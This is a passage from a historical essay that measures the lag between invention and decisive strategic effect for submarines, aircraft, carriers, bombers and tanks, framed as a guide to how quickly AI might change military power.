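# How long military technologies took to change the balance between great powers, and what that implies for AI

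## What counts as invention and what counts as decisive effect

New weapons have rarely changed the balance between great powers soon after their invention. Aircraft, tanks and radar all went through years of trials, small-scale use and argument before a major state could use them to win or hold something it could not have won or held without them. Historians and strategists often study such changes as revolutions in military affairs, which are changes in technology, concepts and organisation that make an established way of fighting obsolete or create a new one. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question of how long these changes take. Some scholars expect AI to transform military effectiveness fairly quickly. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues from the history of electricity that AI's largest military effects will come only after a long delay.

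Past cases cannot settle such a dispute until the start and end of the period are defined. *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations* (Hundley, 1999), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the major technical work on the machine gun was complete by the 1870s. In 1879 a British force with four Gatling guns defeated the Zulu army at Ulundi. In September 1914 German machine guns stopped an Allied advance on the river Aisne. The delay is under ten years if the period ends at Ulundi and about forty if it ends at the Aisne.

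### Five dates

Five events mark a technology's path from the laboratory to the balance of power. The principle date is the year someone first showed the scientific effect behind the technology, whether or not anyone had a weapon in mind. The programme date is the year a great power first funded work to turn that effect into a weapon or military system. The device date is the year someone demonstrated the first working example. First combat use is the first use in war, however small the result. The decisive effect is a change, due largely to the technology, in what one great power could win from another or deny to it, in war or by threat. A lag is the number of years from a stated starting event to the decisive effect.

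Widespread adoption is not among the five. Ding and Dafoe trace electrical equipment through armies, navies and air forces, and give separate dates for its introduction, first use in war and widespread adoption. Adoption suits their purpose because they want to know how far a technology has spread, but every leading navy can own a weapon that has yet to win or deny anything. Invention is an equally poor substitute for decisive effect. Greenwalt, a former American defence official, has proposed a taxonomy of innovation terms that lists invention and diffusion among the enablers of innovation and ties innovation to the capabilities that result.

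A great power is a state with the industry and armed forces to fight any other state through a long war. The membership changes. In 1900, according to Uhlig (2004), in *The Submarine, 1776–1918*, Britain, France and Russia had the three largest navies; by 1914 France had dropped to fifth place and Russia to seventh, while Germany, the United States and Japan had moved up behind Britain. A peer is an opponent of roughly comparable military and industrial strength. Peers need not match each other in every arm. Germany in 1914 had about 60 percent as many modern warships as Britain and was still Britain's peer, because its army and industry made up for the difference. (Hundley's own term, "dominant player", is narrower: it refers to a military organisation with a dominating set of capabilities in one area, such as the British battle fleet in 1918.)

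Counting only decisive effects against peers makes a large difference to the dates. At Omdurman in the Sudan in 1898, six Maxim guns killed most of the 11,000 Dervish soldiers who died, while the British side lost 48. The effect was decisive in any ordinary sense, but it gave European general staffs very little evidence of what the gun would do to an army that had artillery, trenches and machine guns of its own. Many British and French generals went on doubting its value in a European war until 1914.

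### Where the years go

The best-known account of what must follow an invention is *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich. He names four elements of a military revolution. Technological change comes first, followed by systems development, in which armed forces build the technology into a significant number of weapons and other equipment. Operational innovation is finding a new way to use these systems, and organisational adaptation is creating units able to fight that way. All four are necessary, and together he expects them to produce a dramatic gain in combat potential, often tenfold or more. He gives durations for whole revolutions of about fifteen years to half a century, which vary partly because some revolutions began with a single invention and others with a long series of them.

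Hundley divides the same path into more steps. A new technology makes possible a new device, which does something that nobody could do before. Engineers turn the device into a system that performs a military function. Officers then need an operational concept, which is a way of using the system in battle or in a campaign. Finally, the armed force has to write the concept into doctrine and create the units (the force structure) to carry it out. An unsolved military problem drives every step. The steps can occur out of order, as when a concept exists long before any machine good enough to carry it out.

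Hundley's examples of failure show how an otherwise promising technology can stall at each step:

- From technology to device: in the 1950s the reactors and energy conversion needed for a nuclear-powered aircraft existed, but the engine was far too heavy to fly.
- From device to system: electromagnetic guns of the 1970s and 1980s did accelerate small projectiles to several kilometres per second. Parts of the barrel wore out so quickly that crews sometimes had to replace them after every shot, and by 1999 nobody had made a usable weapon of them.
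- From system to concept: in 1870 the French army mounted early machine guns on artillery carriages and placed them beside its field guns, where Prussian artillery outranged and destroyed them. By 1885 several firms were selling workable guns, and most European armies still had no good idea of what to do with them.
- From concept to doctrine and force structure: British colonial troops knew by the 1880s how to use the gun as a direct-fire infantry weapon. The army at home associated the gun with colonial expeditions, thought it out of place in a regular European war, and did not build its doctrine around it.

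A navy can also lose its advantage because its concept is only nearly right. In 1918 Britain had almost a dozen aircraft carriers of various kinds, and no other navy had any. British crews stowed, refuelled and rearmed their aircraft below deck, whereas the Americans and Japanese did much of this in a "deck park" on the flight deck. In 1939 a first-line British carrier held 24 to 30 aircraft, while an American or Japanese one held 80 to 100. British carriers were somewhat smaller, but Hundley regards the lack of a deck park as the larger cause of the difference.

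So the device date comes early in the process, and a lag that starts there includes much work that has little to do with science. Neither scheme defines decisive effect in the sense used above. Krepinevich looks for a large gain in effectiveness, and Hundley asks whether a development made a dominant player's core competency obsolete or created a new one. A navy could pass either test without taking anything from a rival or keeping anything from it.

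### Effects in war, effects by threat, and wars that did not happen

In war, the evidence for a decisive effect is an outcome, such as lost territory, sunk shipping or a halted offensive. The outcome is on record, though historians can argue about how much of it to credit to one technology. When a technology has its effect through threat, that effect is harder to establish, because the evidence is in budgets, war plans and concessions, and sometimes in an attack that a government considered and dropped.

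Krepinevich argues in The National Interest that a military revolution does not need a war to confirm it. His examples are nuclear weapons and the navies of the late nineteenth century, which widely replaced wood, sail and smoothbore cannon with steel, turbines and rifled guns without a war to prove their worth. But plans record what officers believed, and officers have both overestimated and underestimated new weapons. Many American admirals seriously doubted the power of carrier aviation until the battle of Midway in June 1942. Buying copies of a new weapon shows that a rival takes it seriously, but abandoning an aim because of it is much better evidence of a changed balance.

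Sometimes neither kind of evidence is available. The great powers of Europe fought no large-scale war against each other between 1871 and 1914, so a gun perfected in 1875 could not have been tested in such a war for almost four decades. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 provided partial evidence from outside Europe. Both sides used machine guns effectively, and German observers took the idea home. Without that war and the one of 1914, the machine gun would have remained what statisticians call a censored case, in which the outcome has not yet occurred and the observer knows only that the lag exceeds a certain length. A censored case is not evidence that a weapon is weak, or that it would be decisive if a war came. Measured lags therefore depend partly on when wars broke out. If the First World War had begun in 1920, several lags would have been longer even if the engineering had been the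 same.

### The submarine as a test of the definitions

The submarine shows how much depends on these choices. On 11 April 1900 the United States Navy bought the *Holland*, a 64-ton, 54-foot boat named after its designer, John Holland. It ran on a petrol engine at the surface and an electric battery below, and it carried self-propelled torpedoes. Diving planes gave the crew positive control over the boat's vertical movement, which Uhlig thinks was probably Holland's biggest advance over other designers. Ding and Dafoe note that historians generally consider the *Holland* the first modern submarine. Since the Navy bought it after a demonstration, 1900 is if anything a little late as a device date.

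There are older candidates for the first working submarine. In 1776 the one-man *Turtle* tried and failed to fix a bomb to a British warship in New York harbour. In 1864 the hand-cranked Confederate submarine *Hunley* sank a Union warship off Charleston and went down with its whole crew. Both were used in combat decades before any navy had a submarine it could rely on, so the five events do not always fall in the expected order. France launched the electric submarine *Gymnote* in 1888, so the French programme began no later than that year. Counting *Gymnote* as the first working example adds twelve years to the lag.

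The first sign of the submarine's effect was in naval planning, before the *Holland* purchase. Britain had declined to encourage submarines since 1804, when the head of the Admiralty objected that a navy in command of the sea had no use for a weapon that might deprive it of that command. In 1898, when Britain and France nearly went to war over colonies, French manoeuvres suggested that submarines, despite their faults, might threaten British control of the water off an enemy's coast. The Admiralty ordered five boats in 1900. According to Ding and Dafoe, all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. They conclude that the submarine's impact on military effectiveness was apparent before the First World War, which would give a lag of about 13 years.

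The submarine fleets of 1914, however, are a poor guide to what followed. Uhlig gives Britain 73 submarines, France 55, the United States 30, Germany 28 and Russia 22. The British had originally meant theirs to defend harbours and coasts, but submarines proved unsuccessful in that role. Both sides also tried and failed to use them as scouts for the battle fleet, because they were slow and could not use radio under water. Submarines sank warships from the autumn of 1914 onwards, but the large ones were all obsolete. During the war the Germans found a better concept, sending single boats against merchant ships near British and French ports and leaving the British battle fleet alone.

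Germany took two more years to use this concept without restraint, partly because it had too few submarines at first (30 in February 1915, rising to 96 in October 1916) and partly because it feared the United States, whose government objected to attacks without warning. Germany removed the last restrictions in February 1917. By that spring, one in four merchant ships that left British ports failed to return, and the British and German naval commands both expected Britain's position to collapse.

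Britain countered the U-boats with escorted convoys. These gathered ships into a few groups, so most U-boats found none. A U-boat that did find a convoy had to dive to avoid the escorts, and was then usually too slow to get into position to attack. Uhlig cites a fortnight in May 1918 when eight U-boats waited south-west of the British Isles while thirty-six convoys passed. The U-boats found five of the convoys and sank three ships in them, plus two that were sailing alone. A year earlier they would probably have sunk a hundred or more. The escorts sank no U-boats in that fortnight. Britain also repaired and built merchant ships, reorganised its ports and rationed food.

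The table gives the lag in years from each of three starting events to each of three possible end points. The last column is based on the judgement in The National Interest that only the Second World War convinced everyone of the revolution in submarine warfare.

| Start | To 1913: fleets in all leading navies | To 1917: the U-boat crisis | To 1939–1945: general recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunley*, 1864 | 49 | 53 | 75–81 |
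| *Gymnote*, 1888 | 25 | 29 | 51–57 |
| *Holland*, 1900 | 13 | 17 | 39–45 |

The argument for dating the submarine's decisive effect to 1917 is that, for some months that year, a small German force deprived Britain of shipping at a rate both sides thought would end the war, even though Britain had the strongest navy in the world. That would make the lag from the *Holland* about 17 years. Britain and Germany were at peace for the first 14 of those years, so the lag reflects the peace before 1914 as much as it reflects the submarine.

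By a strict definition, the submarine arguably had no decisive effect in 1917. Britain did not starve, and convoys restored its ability to move goods and troops before the war ended. Peifer, writing on war against maritime commerce, holds that the German submarine campaign failed to achieve its political purpose and instead brought the United States into the war when war weariness and revolution threatened the Allies. Uhlig regards the brutality of the sinkings as a main cause of the American declaration of war, and he doubts that the Allies would have won without the Americans. If he is right, the submarine did help to change the balance between great powers in 1917, but it did so to the disadvantage of Germany, which had used it best.

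## Aircraft: from 1903 to the air campaigns of 1940 to 1944

The long peace before 1914 explains much of the submarine's lag, but not the aeroplane's. The great powers went to war less than eleven years after the first powered flight, and they had built very large air forces by the time the war ended in 1918. Yet aircraft did not do much to decide any contest between them until 1940, 22 years later.

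Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled flights in a powered aeroplane in December 1903, so 1903 is both the principle date and the device date. The United States Army asked for bids for a military aeroplane in December 1907 and signed a contract with the Wrights in February 1908. The French and American governments had paid for aeroplanes in the 1890s, but none of those machines flew under control. Counting the American grant of 1898 would move the programme date back by about ten years. Italian pilots first used aeroplanes in combat in 1911, when they scouted Ottoman positions in Libya and dropped small bombs on them.

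In 1918 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) alone had about 22,000 aircraft, but aircraft still served mainly to find the enemy and direct artillery. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, an official study from 1945, judged that the planes of the First World War were too few and too poor to give the armies more than occasional brilliant help. It is hard to credit the result on the Marne in September 1914 largely to aircraft, though the battle offers some case for an earlier date. Airmen helped to detect the German turn east of Paris that opened the way for the Allied counter-attack, but the Allies also had cavalry patrols, captured papers and intercepted radio messages.

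The case for 1940 is much stronger. German aircraft helped the tanks defeat France in May and June, and later that summer British fighters, directed with the help of radar, denied Germany the control of the air it wanted for an invasion. That makes the lag from the Wrights' first flights 37 years. Two other kinds of air warfare took longer.

| Start | To 1940: France and Britain | To 1942: carrier battles in the Pacific | To 1944: bombing of Germany |
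|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flights, 1903 | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| First military contract, 1908 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| First combat use, 1911 | 29 | 31 | 33 |

### The carrier before it could sink anything

On 14 November 1910 Eugene Ely, a civilian pilot, took off from a wooden platform on the American cruiser *Birmingham*. Two months later he landed on another cruiser. Hundley writes that the United States Navy needed almost three decades from 1910 to develop carrier warfare fully, which would be until about 1939. The first carrier battles took place in 1942, 32 years after Ely's take-off.

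Some US naval officers saw the carrier as a striking weapon early on. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) reports that between 1915 and 1917 Henry Mustin, who ran the Navy's flight school, described carrier aircraft as a force for attacking ships and land targets. In February 1921 Admiral William Sims, president of the Naval War College, told a congressional committee that a fleet could probably block a torpedo attack by destroyers but not one by aircraft, which could quickly fly around it and attack from several sides at once. Sims wanted to convert six unfinished battleships into carriers and thought the carrier might become more powerful than the battleship, according to *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021).

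The aircraft of 1921 could not have done what Sims described. In November 1920 the Navy had set off charges on the old battleship *Indiana* to measure what bombs would do to it, but the charges were heavier than any bomb a carrier aircraft could carry to a target. The following summer General William "Billy" Mitchell, an Army airman campaigning for a separate air force, used land-based bombers to sink a captured German battleship, but the ship was at anchor and nobody was shooting back. Van Tol judges that naval aircraft in the 1920s could not carry bombs capable of sinking a major warship. Torpedoes could sink one, but the pilot had to fly so low and straight towards the ship's guns that the attack was close to suicidal.

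The Navy therefore spent the 1920s working out how to use aircraft that did not yet exist. Its first carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* describes it as no real technical advance on British designs, and the Navy meant it only as an experiment. Meanwhile, officers at the War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games with rules based on real performance data from the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. They found that a battleship can keep firing for as long as its guns and shells last, but a carrier strikes in pulses, because it launches a large part of its aircraft together and can then do little until they have returned, refuelled and rearmed. So the side with more aircraft in the air at once has a large advantage, striking first matters a great deal, and the best target is the other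 side's carrier.

Captain Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics at Newport, went to the *Langley* in 1925 to try this out. He worked out how to launch and land more aircraft, and by 1926 the Navy counted the ship as an operational unit. Two much larger carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, then joined the fleet's annual exercises, called fleet problems.

In January 1929 the *Saratoga* left its fleet off southern Mexico with a single cruiser, made a wide sweep to the south and launched 66 aircraft from about 150 miles off the Panama Canal. In theory they destroyed the locks and badly damaged the Army's airfields. Navy Matters' *Fleet Problems Then and Now* (2020) adds that the defenders "sank" the *Saratoga* three times later that day. In 1930 the *Lexington* attacked the *Saratoga* directly, and the *Saratoga*'s side lost both its carriers in under half an hour, according to an account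 published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Three scout bombers "damaged" the front of the *Saratoga*'s flight deck at 8.10 in the morning, the first of 45 dive bombers arrived at 8.29 and put the whole deck out of use, and by about 8.35 fighter bombers had hit the *Langley* as well.

Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the Newport games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific war. The games clearly shaped the exercises and the ships. But the Japanese navy developed carrier warfare independently in the same years, so it was possible to do so without the Newport games. The American work was also less complete than the exercises of 1929 and 1930 suggest. Van Tol finds that the Navy did little in the 1930s on using several carriers together, partly because the naval treaties left it with too few carriers to experiment with. He also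 found no record of the War College gaming the question, which puzzles him. As late as 1938, the Navy's plan for a war with Japan used carriers to scout for the battleships and protect them from air attack.

### Why Britain fell behind

Britain took an early lead in naval aviation. The Royal Navy launched the first air raid from ships in 1914 and had the only carriers in 1918. Sims told Congress in 1921 that he understood the British to be superior in the air "to an extraordinary degree".

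Much of the explanation is that Britain merged its army and navy air services into the RAF in April 1918, and most of the navy's experienced airmen went with them. A career in the RAF depended on belief in the strategic bomber. The Royal Navy was left without senior advocates of aviation like Sims and Reeves in the US Navy, and it had to ask an often hostile Air Ministry for aircraft. The RAF opposed larger air groups for carriers because naval aircraft came out of the same budget as its own bombers.

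This horrified the American navy. In 1925 the navy gave its officers a briefing pack, which Horwood and Price quote at some length, that called the state of the RAF deplorable. The pack is weak evidence about the RAF, since the navy wrote it to defeat Mitchell's campaign for a similar air force in America, but it shows how determined the navy was to keep its own airmen.

Britain's head start also did some harm, because it had built its carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required, and it could not afford to replace them. The carriers' limits shaped the aircraft that Britain designed for them, and those aircraft shaped its tactics. Each ship carried few aircraft, which made it even harder to discover what a large strike could do. The Royal Navy also had no equivalent of the Newport games to help it imagine better ships. Van Tol doubts that it could have overcome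 these obstacles even with the right concept, which suggests that the RAF's control of naval aircraft was only part of the problem.

Another reason, according to The National Interest, is that the three navies were preparing for different wars. Between the wars the Royal Navy had to prepare for a major war in Europe, small wars in the empire and a war with Japan. The Americans and the Japanese each planned chiefly to fight the other in the Pacific, where distances were vast and land airfields few. This helps to explain how Japan kept up with the United States on less than a fifth of its national income. It also means that not all British choices were mistakes. The heavy armoured decks of the later British carriers, for instance, made sense in the Mediterranean, where land-based enemy bombers could reach them.

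The gap between British and American carrier aviation lasted to the end of the war. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes a British carrier attack on oil plants in Sumatra in January 1945. Britain had designed and built twelve of the 124 aircraft that took part, and the rest were American.

### From Taranto to Midway

On the night of 11 November 1940, 21 slow biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put three of its six battleships out of action. This eased Britain's position in the Mediterranean considerably for a few months. November 1940 is the earliest plausible date for a decisive effect by carriers, although Italy repaired two of the battleships and kept contesting the sea routes to North Africa until 1943.

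Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 with six carriers and about 350 aircraft, a concentration no other navy had attempted. The aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships in the harbour. Over the following months Japan conquered much of South-East Asia with no American battle fleet to interfere. In early 1942, however, a sceptic could still say that carriers had proved themselves only against surprised ships at anchor.

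The battle of the Coral Sea in May 1942 removed that objection. The two fleets fought entirely with aircraft and never came within sight of each other, and Japan called off its seaborne invasion of Port Moresby in New Guinea. A month later, at Midway, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers, while the United States lost one, and Japan could no longer choose where to fight next. Luck and codebreaking contributed a great deal to the victory, but only carrier aircraft could have exploited them to achieve that result, so 1942 is the best date for the decisive effect.

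Van Tol dates the mature form of carrier warfare, in which carriers operate as an independent force against both fleets and land targets, as late as 1944. By then the United States had enough carriers to operate in ways that had not been possible before. It had five first-line carriers when war broke out in 1939, and two of them had been sunk by the end of October 1942. According to Hone and colleagues, it finished the war with seventeen new large carriers, eight light carriers and 77 small escort carriers. The war games of the 1930s could not have given the navy experience of handling a fleet that size.

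### The bomber as a forecast

Navies kept testing the carrier, which was a promising idea. Air forces, by contrast, adopted strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry instead of its armed forces) with great confidence and very little testing.

In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet published *The Command of the Air*. He argued that no defence could reliably stop bombers, so a country should put most of its effort into a bombing fleet and strike first. He expected explosives, incendiaries and gas dropped on cities to quickly break the morale of civilians, who would then force their government to make peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF, had independently come to similar views, and air power had too short a history for anyone to refute them. Horwood and Price compare the RAF's staff college to a monastery, in which students learned a fixed doctrine and assumed that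 the means of carrying it out would not be a great problem.

Politicians took the forecasts seriously. Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. In 1937 British planners, extrapolating from the few German raids of the First World War, estimated that a sixty-day air offensive could kill 600,000 people. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in all of the Second World War.

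Fear of a "knock-out blow" from the air may have changed what one great power could win from others. It was one reason Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia at Munich in September 1938, along with their slow rearmament and a strong public wish for peace. The German air force had neither the aircraft nor the bases to deliver such a blow in 1938, so a weapon can evidently produce concessions before it works. If this fear was the main reason for Munich, the threat of air attack had a decisive effect in 1938, and the lag from 1903 falls to 35 years. But it is very hard to say how much the fear contributed, so 1940 remains the safer date.

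### What the cameras recorded

Heavy losses in daylight raids in 1939 and 1940 drove the RAF to bomb at night. Crews then had to find blacked-out targets several hundred miles away with a compass, a watch, an estimate of the wind and whatever they could see of the ground or the stars. They reported success, and War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that the early debriefings seemed encouraging.

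Some of the bombers carried cameras that photographed the ground as they attacked. In the summer of 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant working for Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, compared 633 of these photographs from raids in June and July with the crews' claims. His findings, known as the Butt Report, circulated on 18 August. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

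| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, new moon | 1 in 15 |

These proportions overstate the bombers' accuracy because they leave out the aircraft, about a third of those that set out, that never claimed to have attacked their main target. The share of all sorties that came within five miles was nearer one in five. Navigation was hardest over the Ruhr, Germany's most important industrial region, because of industrial haze and strong defences.

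Twenty years had passed since Douhet's book, and Britain had been at war for almost two years. The RAF could have run a test of this kind over Britain in the 1930s, but it had not done so on any useful scale because it assumed in its doctrine that crews would find a city.

The report strengthened the case for radio and radar aids to navigation, and for specialist crews, called Pathfinders, to mark targets. It also pushed the RAF towards aiming at whole cities, the only targets that most crews could hit. The new methods helped but did not always work. An official Canadian history describes a 1943 raid on Berlin in which the Pathfinders marked the wrong area. Of the 468 photographs that analysts could plot, only five were within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still destroyed thirteen industrial works and more than 2,000 houses. A city as large as Berlin was difficult to miss altogether,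 so aiming at whole cities at least suited the RAF's accuracy.

### Escorts, oil and the argument about 1944

The Americans bombed by day, when crews could see their targets. They expected heavily armed bombers in close formation to protect themselves. On 14 October 1943 they sent 291 bombers to the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, beyond the range of their escorts, and German fighters and guns brought down 60. No air force could accept such losses for long, so the Americans stopped making unescorted deep raids.

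The remedy was a fighter that could fly as far as the bombers and still fight over the target. The American P-51 Mustang, with a British-designed Merlin engine and extra fuel tanks that the pilot dropped before combat, was escorting bombers to Berlin by March 1944. The German air force had to fight to defend its factories, and it lost experienced pilots faster than it could train new ones. By June the Allies had such control of the air over France that German aircraft could barely interfere with the Normandy landings.

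The Strategic Bombing Survey, whose teams were examining the results in Germany before the war ended, concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. That judgement covered support for the armies and the war against U-boats as well as the bombing of Germany. The survey's detailed findings gave much less support to the pre-war theory. German civilians who were bombed became depressed and tired but mostly kept working. German factories built almost 40,000 aircraft in 1944, against fewer than 16,000 in 1942. Only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Attacks on synthetic oil plants from May 1944 and on railways from that autumn did far more damage to the German war effort than most earlier bombing.

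Historians disagree about how much to credit to the bombers. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), argues that the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 halted the growth of German arms production for months, which would bring the effect forward by a year. Richard Overy, in *Why the Allies Won* (1995), stresses the guns, fighters and men that Germany had to keep at home. But Robert Pape argues in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that bombing did not coerce Germany, which fought on until armies had overrun it. They disagree partly about what to compare bombing with, since the same factories and crews could have been used for something else. Dating the effect to 1944 is defensible because the defeat of the German fighter force changed what Britain and the United States could attempt on land. The date fits Douhet's theory less well, because no great power in Europe surrendered through the collapse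 of civilian morale that he had predicted.

### What the aeroplane was waiting for

Developing more powerful engines took longer than anything else. The Wrights' engine of 1903 produced about 12 horsepower, and the Merlin in a Mustang of 1944 produced around 1,500. Range, bomb load and speed all depended on this increase in power. Hone and colleagues describe the Bureau of Aeronautics' basic strategy as promoting more powerful engines and then inviting manufacturers to design aircraft around them. Commercial aviation also helped, as airlines and their suppliers in the 1930s often adopted new technology before the Army and Navy could. Even with better ideas, armies and navies probably could not have shortened this stage by much.

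In both night navigation and long-range escort, a mistaken belief added years to a delay that had begun as a technical one. Radio aids good enough to guide a bomber at night took years of research, but the RAF started that research late because it had not measured how badly its bombers navigated. Under its doctrine, there was no problem to measure. External fuel tanks were simple and had been in use before the war, but American air commanders gave long-range escorts real priority only in 1943, as losses mounted.

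Carriers suffered from this less, at least in the American navy, because their advocates kept looking for what would go wrong. When engines and bombs became good enough in the late 1930s, the United States and Japan already had crews, ships and a workable concept for using them. Britain could have had the same engines but was still flying biplanes from its carriers when it attacked Taranto.

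## Tanks: from 1915 to the fall of France

The best date for the tank's decisive effect is also 1940, when German tanks and aircraft helped to defeat France. The tank had a much shorter history than the aeroplane. In February 1915 the British Admiralty set up a Landship Committee to find a vehicle that could cross trenches under machine-gun fire. The committee's first prototype, later nicknamed Little Willie, moved under its own power that September. So 1915 is both the programme date and the device date, and the lag to 1940 is 25 years.

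The principle date is harder to fix, because no single scientific discovery lies behind the tank. Its designers combined a petrol engine, armour plate and caterpillar tracks, all of which existed before the war. The tracks were the newest part. Benjamin Holt, an American maker of farm machinery, tested a tracked steam tractor in November 1904. Counting from that test, the lag to the fall of France in 1940 is 36 years.

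The British used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. They had 49, and about a third broke down or got stuck before the attack began. Fitzsimonds and van Tol (1994) date the tank's introduction later, to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917.

| Start | To 1918: Amiens | To 1940: France |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked tractor, 1904 | 14 | 36 |
| Landship Committee and prototype, 1915 | 3 | 25 |
| First combat use, 1916 | 2 | 24 |

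### Cambrai and 1918

The British first used tanks en masse at Cambrai. They had nearly 500, of which 378 were fighting tanks and most of the others carried supplies. The ground was firm, and the Germans had little warning because the artillery opened fire without the usual days of preparation. According to The National Interest, the attackers broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours.

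By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action. German fire had stopped 65 of them, 71 had broken down and 43 had got stuck. The remaining crews had spent the day in heat and engine fumes, in machines with a top speed of about four miles an hour. Wireless sets were too short-ranged and unreliable to control a moving battle, so commanders in the rear often learned of a gap in the German line hours after it had opened.

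The British had cavalry divisions waiting to ride through the gap, so Krepinevich is slightly too harsh when he writes in The National Interest that they had made no plans to exploit such a rapid break. But the cavalry's orders came late, a canal bridge they needed collapsed under a tank, and a few machine guns were enough to stop horsemen. The army also had little fresh infantry in reserve. Even with more reliable tanks, the British would have had nothing fast and well protected enough to follow them. On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked and recovered much of the lost ground without using any tanks.

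Tanks contributed more in 1918. More than 300 French tanks, many of them small Renaults with a rotating turret, took part in the July counter-attack near Soissons that ended the last German offensive. At Amiens on 8 August, 414 British tanks helped the infantry advance up to eight miles in a day. Only 145 were fit to fight the next day, and only six on 12 August.

The Allies would probably have won in the autumn of 1918 without tanks, though with more infantry casualties, since they kept advancing with few working ones. Germany was short of men and food, American troops were arriving in large numbers, and the Allied artillery had become very good. One argument for dating the tank's decisive effect to these months, which would make the lag three years, is that a German staff officer, Major von dem Bussche, told party leaders in Berlin on 2 October that the army could no longer win and gave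 the enemy's tanks as one of the main reasons. But the army had an obvious motive for blaming a machine.

### What four armies did with twenty years

Britain came out of the First World War with the most experience of tanks. By 1928 the British were working on a radical experimental mechanised brigade (Citino, *The War Hitler Won*, 2011). In 1931 Brigadier Charles Broad manoeuvred a whole tank brigade by radio on Salisbury Plain, partly in fog. Little came of this for several years, because money was short, much of the army was garrisoning the empire, and until early 1939 the government did not intend to send a large force to the Continent. Britain's only armoured division was still on its way to France when the Germans attacked.

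The French built excellent tanks and wanted most of them to support infantry, in battles that senior officers would control step by step. France did concentrate some of its tanks, although Hundley writes that it spread them more or less equally through all its divisions. By May 1940 the cavalry had three mechanised divisions, and the army had three armoured divisions, with a fourth still assembling. The army had formed all the armoured divisions since January, and they had hardly trained as divisions. Many other tanks remained in separate battalions attached to the infantry.

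The Soviet Union went further than either on paper. Its theorists planned "deep operations", in which tanks, aircraft and airborne troops would attack the whole depth of a defence at once, and it created its first large mechanised corps in 1932. In 1937 Stalin ordered the shooting of Marshal Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of these ideas, along with many other officers. In November 1939 the Red Army decided to break up its large tank corps, partly because small numbers of tanks had done poorly in the Spanish Civil War. It began to re-form them only after France fell.

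Germany had the least to work with, since the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to own tanks. Its army exercised with dummy tanks, studied foreign writers, and trained officers at a secret school in the Soviet city of Kazan from 1929 to 1933. It formed three panzer (armoured) divisions in 1935 and had ten by May 1940. Citino describes a panzer division as combining tanks with infantry, artillery, reconnaissance, supply and bridging units that could all keep up with the tanks. General Heinz Guderian, a former signals officer who helped to create these divisions, insisted that the tanks have radios.

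Citino thinks the German army got ahead partly because it was fitting new machines into a doctrine it already had, which is a much smaller task than inventing both. Prussia had been a small state among larger ones, and its generals had long wanted short wars of movement that ended in encirclement. Such wars required junior commanders who would act without waiting for orders. The tank and the aeroplane gave this old method the speed and striking power it had lacked in the trenches.

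### The tanks of 1940

The Allies lost despite having more tanks than Germany. World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch* gives France more than 3,200 for the campaign and Germany about 2,400. British, Belgian and Dutch vehicles, including British tanks still in transit, brought the Allied total to about 4,200.

About three-fifths of the German tanks were Panzer Is, which carried only machine guns, or Panzer IIs, which had a 20 mm gun. Neither could do much damage to French tanks armed with guns of 37 mm or more. On 16 May a French Char B, a heavy tank with armour up to 60 mm thick, drove into the village of Stonne, near Sedan, destroyed thirteen German tanks and drove out with about 140 hits on its armour. The Germans lost 839 tanks in the whole campaign, about a third of those they started with.

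The Panzer III and IV, the larger tanks that made up a minority of the German tank force, were easier to fight from than French tanks. According to Armorama's *German Tanks in France 1940*, a French commander had to aim, load and fire the main gun himself, while the German design put three men in the turret and left the commander free to command. Both armies had radios, as Krepinevich notes, but most French tanks had none, so a French company commander often had to signal with flags or get out and talk to his crews. Fuel was another French weakness. On 15 May German tanks caught part of a French armoured division refuelling in Belgium, and within a day or two the division had lost most of its strength.

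French armour did well when it fought as a concentrated force and had time to deploy. Near Hannut in Belgium, two French mechanised divisions held up two panzer divisions from 12 to 14 May and inflicted serious losses before withdrawing. But the main German attack was crossing the Meuse at Sedan, about 100 kilometres to the south.

### Was there a blitzkrieg?

Many accounts attribute the German victory to blitzkrieg ("lightning war"), a doctrine of using massed tanks and aircraft to break through a front and race into the enemy's rear. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser 2013), an official German history first published in 1995, argues that Germany had no such doctrine ready for the campaign and that its victory was far from inevitable.

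Germany adopted this plan late, having first meant to put its main effort through central Belgium. *Germans invade the Low Countries* recounts that in January 1940 an aircraft carrying a draft of the earlier plan came down in Belgium and the Allies captured the papers. Hitler then took up a riskier proposal from General Erich von Manstein to send most of the tanks through the wooded hills of the Ardennes and on to the Channel. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, had at first opposed it.

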